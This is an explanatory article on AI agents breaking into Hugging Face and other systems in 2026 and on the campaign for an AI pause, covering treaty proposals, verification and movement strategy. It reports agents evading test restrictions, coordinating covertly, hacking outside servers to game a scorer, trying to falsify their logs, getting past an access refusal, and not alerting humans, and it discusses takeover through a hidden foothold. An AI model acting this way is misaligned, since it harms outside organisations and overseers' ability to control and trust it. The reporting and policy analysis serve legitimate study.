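# Public Reaction to AI Safety Incidents and the Campaign for a Pause

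## The incidents of 2026 and the groups that responded

Protest groups, some researchers and a few politicians are campaigning for a pause in artificial intelligence (AI), meaning a temporary halt to training AI systems more capable than today's. The campaign dates from 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking for such a halt and the first campaign groups formed. In its early years, the case for a pause rested mostly on predictions. Then, in the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that systems under test had broken into the computers of outside organisations, although nobody had directed them at those targets. Among campaigners, company staff, politicians and the wider public, some concluded that development should halt, others that it should only slow down, and others that slowing it would be a mistake.

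A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An *agent* is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as running code or using the internet, over many steps. A company can run one model as hundreds of agents at once, each with its own task. An *AI safety incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts beyond what its developers authorised, in a way that bears on whether people can control such systems. A *warning shot* is an incident serious enough to reveal a danger but small enough that people still have time to respond. A *pause* is a temporary halt to training models more capable than today's, while existing models stay in use.

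### The Hugging Face break-in

The incident that set off most of the reaction began while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test, called ExploitGym, and intended the agents to work separately and without the internet. Before July, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents stuck on those tasks rarely gave up. They got round both restrictions, exchanged messages through a shared internal system, and looked for help on outside services. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and data sets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a smaller part came from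 GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

The damage was mainly unauthorized access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal data sets and several credentials, and the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or data. Agents also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. The following week, they got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

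The public learned of this in stages. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by "an autonomous AI agent system" and said that it did not know which model was behind it. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the case as apparently one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI did not yet know that the agent was its own when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected its data. An internal alert went off on 19 July, staff traced the attack to their own tests on 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlighted OpenAI's account, from a talk in August,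 that it discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

According to Axios, a team inside OpenAI had already seen an agent using the improvised message board in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided to let the test continue. OpenAI conceded in its technical report of 26 August that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

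On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on what they had learned during six days on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted this with the earlier belief that one or two agents had carried out the attack.

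The investigators also corrected OpenAI's July explanation that its models were after the answers to the test. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, the agents had a universal way of cheating on ExploitGym within four hours. They spent the following days on the automatic scorer, which they believed, from published material about the test, would reject an answer without a proper solution behind it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked, and some tried to falsify the logs of their own actions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for a proper solution, so the effort gained them nothing. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* highlighted the investigators' finding that, among the many transcripts, there were between three and six cases of an agent briefly considering whether to alert a human,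 and none of those agents did so.

The outside investigators acknowledged limits to their report. OpenAI set the study period as 7 to 13 July, which left out most of the following week, when the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The public has only the company's account of what happened inside OpenAI after 13 July. The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to help them work through the transcripts, and wrote that they could not rule out that it had misled them.

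OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and traced some of the behaviour to its own training methods, which had in some cases rewarded models for completing tasks by unintended means. The incident was therefore partly a failure of security and partly a failure of *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. A company can repair an insecure test environment in weeks, but behaviour learned in training stays with the model wherever it is used.

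### Other breaches in 2026

OpenAI's admission prompted other companies to check their own records. On 23 July Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival and the developer of the Claude models, began to review 141,006 past test runs. A week later, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed break-ins at three organisations. Meta found similar cases, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that an OpenAI agent had also entered an Australian government website on 18 June, though Australians did not hear of it until late September.

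| When it happened | When it became public | What happened and what it harmed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April 2026 | 30 July | Three Claude models under test entered the systems of three outside organisations. They took credentials and reached several hundred rows of one organisation's data; malicious code from one model ran on 15 real systems. | Anthropic |
| 18 June 2026 | 24 September | An OpenAI agent reached non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names; OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records. | Information Age |
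| During testing before release | By late August | Meta's models reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and hacked into companies. | Center for AI Safety |
| During cyber testing | August | The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported agents taking unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. | Center for AI Safety |

Anthropic argued that its cases differed from OpenAI's because its models had not broken out of anything. A misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left the internet connected while the instructions described a simulation without internet access, so the models attacked real systems on the assumption that they were part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company's interpretation is a fair account of much of what happened,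 but not all of it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after its logged reasoning had identified the target as real. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its next step would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. Only the newest of the three models stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging but conceded that three isolated cases could not establish a trend.

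The Australian breach happened during a research task, not a hacking exercise. OpenAI had given the agent a question about public spending on medicines, and when the portal refused it some of the information, the agent found a way round the restriction. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", and much of the government's anger was about how long OpenAI took to report the breach. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counted 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's notification, which was emailed to a public mailbox. OpenAI had found the breach on 11 August, a month before sending the email.

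These events were small as data breaches. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian hacks alongside the Medicare story, including one in 2022 that exposed the details of 9.5 million customers of the telephone company Optus. The Medicare hack exposed nothing of that kind. It made the news because it could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

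Hugging Face detected its intruder, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, and Albanese asked investigators to find out why his government's systems had missed the breach too. Public knowledge of AI safety incidents in 2026 therefore depends a good deal on what the companies looked for and when they chose to publish their findings. In studies of public opinion, the date of disclosure matters more than the date of the event. A poll taken in August could reflect the Hugging Face attack but not the Medicare breach, even though the breach came first.

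### How experts reacted

Specialists first asked for information. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported a growing number of such calls three days after OpenAI's admission. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now directs a research centre at Georgetown University, wanted "far more details" and more visibility into how AI companies use their models internally before release. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know whether the lead agent had been aware of the hacking. Greenblatt posted a list of 13 points to investigate. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company was still investigating, and a spokesperson promised a technical report without giving a date. Greenblatt later pursued some of his questions as one of the three outside investigators.

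The outside report set off a second, stronger wave of alarm five weeks after the admission. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, collected the responses. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that readers would have dismissed the same events as "too on the nose" in a story. Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was describing a path in which agents gain a hidden, lasting foothold inside an AI company and then recruit later, more capable models. She expected frontier agents to be able to establish such a foothold within about six months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed to the uninvestigated week at OpenAI and argued that the public evidence did not rule out that agents already had such a foothold, though he doubted that they did. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that no laboratory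 had a robust solution to these problems.

Cotra's "50%" is a judgement about how the agents behaved and can't be checked like a measurement, though she had spent days with the transcripts. In the second wave, experts who were already worried became more so, which is weak evidence about anyone else. Cotra had been warning about rapid AI progress for at least three years. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who called the attack a wake-up call, had signed a July letter in which nearly 1,400 technology workers asked the American government to prepare for a coordinated slowdown.

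Still, only public knowledge of the attack had changed between July and late August. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an account by one of the investigators, shows how little the early coverage had conveyed even to a specialist. The investigator had seen reports of agents "leaving notes" for one another and had suspected a garbled reference to something routine. Most newspaper readers are unlikely to have understood more.

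### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). *Superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work; "self-improving" refers to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade,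 and he urged other researchers to use the moment to "call for different conditions".

Two Anthropic employees publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at above 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there and stressed that he was speaking for himself, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Forlini (2026) reported that Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by 10 September, and complained that he had not said what anyone should do about the risk.

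Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic to say this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left the company after four months, two months before the shares would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners later. The article called him a whistleblower, which is not quite right because he exposed no hidden act. His message was not new either, as Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Nolan recalled a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of AI advances causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question specified a loss of human control. This occasion differed in the size of the audience and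 in the readiness of colleagues still inside the company to agree under their own names.

The Hugging Face attack was an incident, so investigators can establish when it happened, whom it affected and what damage it did. Coxon's resignation was a warning that something may happen, and the force of a warning depends on who gives it and whether people believe them. Incidents and warnings are easy to confuse. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents whose entries an AI system helps to write. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) and OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) both explain why the monitor labels the event "an incident or hazard", though in the second case no AI system had done anything.

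It is difficult to separate the effects of the break-ins and the post on public opinion in September 2026. Marks cited the summer's hacks as grounds for worry, and Coxon told Axios that the recent cyber incidents had made the danger evident. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) and other press reports of the resignation retold the break-ins as background, so some readers probably first learned of both from the same article. If public concern rose after 8 September, the cause could be the break-ins, the post, or the post reminding people of the break-ins.

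### The campaign groups

The main groups campaigning for a halt or for binding limits differ in their methods as much as in their demands. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* described four of the five groups below in November 2025. The fifth, Humans in Control, has published its own account of its aims.

- **PauseAI** (2023, founded by the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma, with local groups in several countries) demands a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems.
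- **PauseAI US** (United States, led by the former animal welfare activist Holly Elmore) makes the same demand and commits itself to lawful, nonviolent protest.
- **Stop AI** (2024, United States) opposes the building of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, and uses civil disobedience such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.
- **ControlAI** (2023, Britain) holds no demonstrations and presses lawmakers to recognise publicly that AI could cause human extinction.
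- **Humans in Control** (January 2026, United States) wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control, and is recruiting volunteers to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 presidential election.

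## The case for a pause

The groups that want a pause published their four-step argument well before July 2026. First, they say, developers cannot reliably control the systems they build. Second, those systems are gaining abilities faster than anyone is learning to control them. Third, no company or country can safely stop alone, because its rivals would carry on. Fourth, governments should therefore sign a binding treaty that halts the training of more capable general-purpose models until somebody knows how to make them safe. Many people accept the first two or three steps but reject the last, so it matters which steps the incidents of 2026 support.

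### Whether developers can control their systems

The fullest version of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues start from how companies make their models. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numerical settings, and the model's behaviour emerges from these rather than from code that engineers write line by line, so nobody can set a model's goals by hand or look up why it made a choice. They point to faults that companies have tried and failed to remove. Users can still coax models into producing forbidden output, and models still lie to users and exploit loopholes to score well (*reward hacking*).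 They argue that developers who cannot fix these faults are unlikely to manage the harder job of controlling something cleverer than people.

The Hugging Face break-in supports this step better than any other, because the agents got around the limits OpenAI had set for them. Common Dreams quoted Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, who stressed that no outsider had misused the model: "The AI itself was the attacker."

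However, the attack began in a hacking test with reduced safeguards. In the same article, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to words like "rogue". She thought people were mistaking a faulty reward, on a task the developers had set, for autonomy. Her account of the mechanism is close to the campaigners' own. Their argument doesn't require a malicious AI, and a model that breaks through other people's defences to pursue a badly specified reward is a textbook case of misalignment. They disagree with Khlaaf about whether such a fault is an ordinary defect that engineers can repair or an early case of one that gets worse as models improve, and one break-in isn't enough evidence to decide.

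A break-in is evidence that AI could kill everyone only if one also assumes that companies will build systems far more capable than people, that those systems will have goals nobody chose, and that the first serious failure will be too large to undo. Scher and colleagues argue that such systems might eliminate humans either to stop them from building rival AIs or as a side effect of pursuing goals that do not include human survival. They admit that they do not fully defend their claim that developers will fail to solve alignment in time.

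They answer demands for direct evidence by arguing that the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure, so a government that waits for proof will wait too long. This is reasonable as far as it goes, but it also limits what campaigners can conclude from the summer of 2026. If the dangerous failures will differ from today's, today's failures are weak evidence either for or against the danger.

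The case for a pause doesn't depend on certainty that AI would cause a catastrophe, however. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with present techniques would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues base their policy on the much weaker claim that even a 10 percent chance is unacceptable, and they note that nuclear power regulators guard against accidents hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Those percentages are opinions about something that has never happened. Still, to defeat the weaker claim, a critic has to show that the risk is very small, which is harder than showing that it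 is uncertain.

### Speed, competition and the step to a treaty

The second step in the argument is that AI is advancing quickly. Scher and colleagues write that in about five years, models went from failing to hold a conversation to solving hard exam questions and, by some companies' own account, writing a substantial share of their code. They expect another jump once AI systems can do AI research themselves, which some independent experts' median forecasts place between 2028 and 2033. Far more capable systems could follow within months or a few years. Many people inside the industry share the worry. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the July letter from technology workers, who saw "a real risk" that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

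The incidents are weaker evidence here. OpenAI's monitoring plainly lagged behind its models in July 2026, but showing that the gap is widening would take at least two measurements, and that summer provides only one. In Anthropic's three cases, only the newest model stopped, which is slight evidence against a widening gap, but three cases are too few to support either side.

The groups have unusual allies for the third step. Fortune (2026) reported after the break-in that AI companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules, because a company that slowed down by itself would lose ground to less careful rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI's technical staff, who wrote: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." The same article attributed roughly 40 percent of the American stock market's value to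 expected AI growth, which suggests how much a company would risk by stopping. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If America and China paused together, it would take perhaps a couple of years for somebody else to catch up.

Testimony from people who would lose from a halt deserves some weight. But "nobody can stop alone" is also a convenient belief for anyone who would rather not stop, and it excuses every company equally. The break-ins showed what the models could do, but they provide almost no evidence for or against this belief. Testing it would require seeing whether a company that slowed down lost its position.

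Most of the disagreement is over the last step, from "nobody can stop alone" to "so governments must make everyone stop". Scher and colleagues reject several alternatives, including strict licensing, a joint international project and an American push to take the lead, because nobody, regulators included, yet knows how to align a superintelligence. They grant that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technologies but argue that this case is an exception. Others who were just as alarmed in July asked for less. Common Dreams quoted Theo Bearman, a former British government adviser on AI regulation, who called the break-in "a quintessential warning shot" and concluded that frontier models needed meaningful regulation. Wildeford wanted the government to see what companies were building. Neither called for a halt in those remarks.

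The incident is also an awkward argument for a pause, because a pause leaves existing models in use. A treaty that halted new training on 1 July would still have left GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, running in the same leaky test environment ten days later. The campaigners' case is about its successors, and the break-in supports that case mainly by illustrating what a more capable model might do.

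### From a six-month letter to a treaty

The demand has changed a lot since the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. According to Techyes, the signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but the laboratories did not pause. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian six months later that he had not expected them to. He said many executives had privately wanted a pause, but "no company can pause alone". The letter's failure became an argument for the third step above. The letter also gave PauseAI its central idea, according to Transformer.

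*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty from November 2023, set two limits on the computing power that goes into a model. States would agree not to develop models above the higher limit and to regulate those above the lower one. PauseAI adopted a similar approach. In October 2024 its proposal still asked for a halt to systems "more powerful than GPT-4", through a treaty that every member of the United Nations would sign (PauseAI, 2024). Four months later, PauseAI (2025) had replaced GPT-4 in its opening line with "the most powerful general AI systems". It complained that three international summits had produced nothing legally binding, and it wanted a faster process that no single country could veto. The April 2026 version goes further on what happens after a pause, and would let a large enough coalition of countries block the release of even a *safe*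 superhuman system if they objected to its instructions or values (PauseAI, 2026).

These revisions followed advances in the technology. A ceiling at GPT-4's level would have halted progress at the frontier in 2023, but MIRI's *Summary* of its own treaty cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models at the scale GPT-4 was first to reach. Today, the same ceiling would forbid companies from training new models like those they already sell.

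On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories who rarely appear together, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

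Signatories interpreted the statement differently. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, described it in a comment reproduced by Hardin as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The wording allows both readings, which probably helped to attract so many people. The statement goes further than the 2023 letter in setting no end date. But it is weaker in another respect, because it names a hypothetical end product and sets no limit on training, so a company could keep building larger models and claim that none of them was a superintelligence.

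### What the groups ask for today

Supporters of a halt now make several distinct demands. PauseAI wants a treaty and an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would approve large training runs before they began and models before their release. PauseAI calls the pause temporary, but it accepts that alignment may turn out to be impossible, in which case it would never allow such systems to be trained.

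Stop the AI Race, a group led by the activist Michael Trazzi, first wants a commitment from the companies. On the page for its June march in San Francisco, Stop The AI Race (2026) demanded only that each chief executive publicly promise to pause frontier development if every other laboratory does the same. The group cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said in January that he would be open to this, and an encouraging remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, but complained that Anthropic had since dropped an older commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous. An executive risks little by making the promise, because it binds nobody until everybody has made it, but this also means that a single refusal would void it. Trazzi considers the promise insufficient. According to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, his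 group also wants an international agreement that covers China, with researchers moving from building larger models to safety work and narrower applications.

ControlAI proposes in a policy brief that a country set up a regulator to license frontier developers and prohibit specific dangerous abilities. These include unauthorised replication, autonomous self-improvement and "environmental breakout", meaning escape from the environment meant to contain the system. OpenAI's agents did roughly that in July, so prohibiting it is more directly relevant to the incident than capping training. MIRI's researchers make the most severe of the four proposals. They want America and China to lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence everywhere, possibly for decades.

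| Group | Who would have to act | What would stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Governments, through a treaty | Training of general models above a set size or ability, unless their safety is guaranteed | Narrow systems, such as image recognition for cancer diagnosis, and approved training runs |
| Stop The AI Race | Company chief executives, by public promise | Frontier development, once every laboratory agrees | Use of existing models |
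| ControlAI | National governments, through a regulator | Systems with prohibited abilities, and unlicensed frontier development | Licensed development |
| MIRI | America and China first, then other states | Training above a low limit, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Current AI applications and narrow research, such as medical diagnosis |

Some supporters of a treaty would make the halt conditional. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a plan in which government AI safety institutes audit models above a certain size and may order a pause if they find the risk unacceptable. MIRI does not favour waiting for such a finding. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against smaller steps that only keep the option of a halt open, because MIRI doubts that the evidence will get much clearer before it is too late.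 Yet MIRI's summary sketches a gradual path to adoption, from shared promises about cyberattacks, through advance notice of large training runs, to binding limits. These positions are compatible if the opposition to smaller steps is advice and the gradual path is a guess about what governments will do.

### How inspectors would verify a halt

No government would pause AI development on trust, so a treaty needs a way for each side to check that the other is complying. Software is easy to hide, so campaigners want to monitor the hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. MIRI notes that the supply chain is narrow: Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the machines it uses come only from the Dutch firm ASML.

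Under MIRI's plan, governments would first find the chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections, whistleblowers and their intelligence services. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Officials would track new chips from the factory onwards. Inspectors at each facility would check whether the chips were running existing models, which would remain legal, or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

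The limits on training are measured in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and would have to accept monitoring. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal, as would further training of an existing model above 10²³. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵, over ten times the proposed maximum, and Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. They chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. PauseAI's limit in 2025 was ten times higher.

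A state that suspected cheating could ask for an inspection at short notice. Most of these procedures have precedents in nuclear and chemical arms control. Penalties would start with closer monitoring and sanctions. As a last resort, MIRI's treaty would permit narrowly targeted cyberattacks or military strikes on a facility developing superintelligence.

The main doubt is whether counting operations will remain a reliable way to gauge a model's ability. Researchers keep finding more efficient methods, so the same chips produce a better model each year. PauseAI itself foresees a day when someone could train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. Data-centre inspections would not detect training done that way.

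Both PauseAI and MIRI respond by also proposing limits on research into more efficient training, better chips, and methods that spread training across many small sites. Such research is harder to monitor than a data centre, whose electricity use inspectors can check. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty, Scher (2025) acknowledged how hard it would be to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. If AI systems are about to speed up AI research, as the campaigners' second premise holds, more efficient training methods will arrive sooner, and the treaty will become harder to verify just when its supporters consider it most urgent. Scher and colleagues accept this and take it as a reason to act early, while frontier training still needs large data centres.

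Critics raise two further problems with any pause. The first is *overhang*. If chips keep improving during the halt, the first models trained after it could be a sudden leap in capability. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* responds that the group would also pause relevant hardware improvements, and would not lift the halt until people know how to build safe AI. The second problem is that safety researchers may need advanced models to study. PauseAI would approve certain training runs for them, which helps, but someone would have to decide which runs were safe enough to allow. MIRI's researchers acknowledge other drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, America would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, investors would lose money, and enforcement would create some openings for authoritarian governments.

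### How PauseAI expects to succeed

Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. PauseAI's answer is the most developed part of its case. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI (a separate organisation from PauseAI US), argue that politicians have already heard good arguments about AI risk but lack a reason to act on them. They wrote that their money would run out in four months, in October 2026, which dates the post to June. They had therefore described what a sudden crisis could do for a prepared movement before the July break-in, when most of the public had not yet heard of anything like it.

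Their main example is Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who spoke with them at a conference in Brussels in February. They report that she agreed with their position but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes think many legislators are in her situation. A politician who acts early on an unfamiliar risk antagonizes a powerful industry and looks foolish alone if she is wrong, while one who waits can share the blame with everybody else. If voters visibly care, acting becomes the safer choice. One legislator's answer is weak evidence for this, since asking for more public support is also a common way to decline politely.

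The authors list five conditions for a pause:

1. a public mandate visible enough to reward leaders who sign a treaty;
2. agreement among experts and other elites that pausing is the responsible course;
3. enough political will in several major powers to make refusal unattractive;
4. a technical and legal framework that is ready to use;
5. the capacity to turn a triggering event into political action.

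PauseAI hopes to supply the first, third and fifth, and leaves the others mostly to experts and policy organisations such as MIRI. The fifth depends on what the writers and organisers Mark and Paul Engler call the "moment of the whirlwind", a sudden surge of participation, far beyond a movement's usual membership, after a dramatic event. For a short time, politically impossible changes become achievable. According to da Rui and Fournes, only a movement that already exists and is waiting can use such a moment.

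To explain how politicians judge a movement, advocates of a pause cite four signals identified by the sociologist Charles Tilly: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. On this view, many clumsy letters from voters still work, because legislators count them and notice that the writers took the trouble to write. PauseAI's emailing tool lets a supporter contact a representative in under a minute, which increases the number of messages but makes each one weaker evidence of commitment.

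PauseAI wants other groups to exist, partly because of an idea it also borrows from the activist Bill Moyer, who held that lasting movements need people in four roles. *Citizens* treat the concern as normal and legitimate, *reformers* work inside institutions, *rebels* force the issue from the margins, and *change agents* organise ordinary people into a majority. Da Rui and Fournes, who treat Moyer's scheme as a rule of thumb, place PauseAI among the change agents and ControlAI among the reformers. PauseAI holds protests to show the size and seriousness of its support, and it refuses to work with anyone it expects to encourage violence.

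Parts of the theory rest on better evidence than the Brussels anecdote. Its proponents cite Doug McAdam's study of volunteers for Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Everyone who applied believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends who were going and earlier experience of organising. PauseAI accordingly trains local organisers to recruit people they know and to train other organisers. The study supports this method of recruitment, but it doesn't show that a large membership produces treaties. The theory's proponents acknowledge that governments agreed on a moratorium on human cloning without a mass movement, but reply that the commercial and military interests behind AI are far stronger.

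In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht doubts that a movement suits this cause. He argues that people join for a specific demand and come to see any change to it as betrayal, while sensible AI policy has to keep changing. PauseAI's record partly supports his argument, since the group has already had to move its proposed threshold away from GPT-4. Da Rui and Fournes say that the pause is an instrument and that they would back a better one if it appeared, but also that a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand". The two statements cannot both be entirely true of the same supporters. The movement's focus could also drift. A founding director of PauseAI's Australian branch, commenting under the post, estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints against AI.

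PauseAI was a small organisation that had spent under $600,000 across more than 15 countries since 2023. About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. It needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. Fournes was more than 80 percent confident that, with ten times the resources, PauseAI could build a large and effective movement within two years. The theory is hard to refute, because if a crisis came and no surge followed, its proponents could blame a lack of preparation. But they did make two observable predictions, that a surge should follow the right kind of event and that a group with organisers already in place should be able to hold on to part of it. When the test came on 16 July, with Hugging Face's disclosure of the break-in, PauseAI had about three months of funding left and a rapid-response system that it had used once.

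## The case for slowing down without a halt

When the Hugging Face break-in became public, many of the people who build frontier models shared PauseAI's concern that development might soon move too fast. But instead of a halt, they wanted a way to deliberately slow frontier development so that safety work could keep up, which they call *pacing*.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later approached 1,400. About a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, according to a plain-text copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Those who signed openly included Anthropic chief executive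 Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman did not sign, but Axios reported him as saying that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

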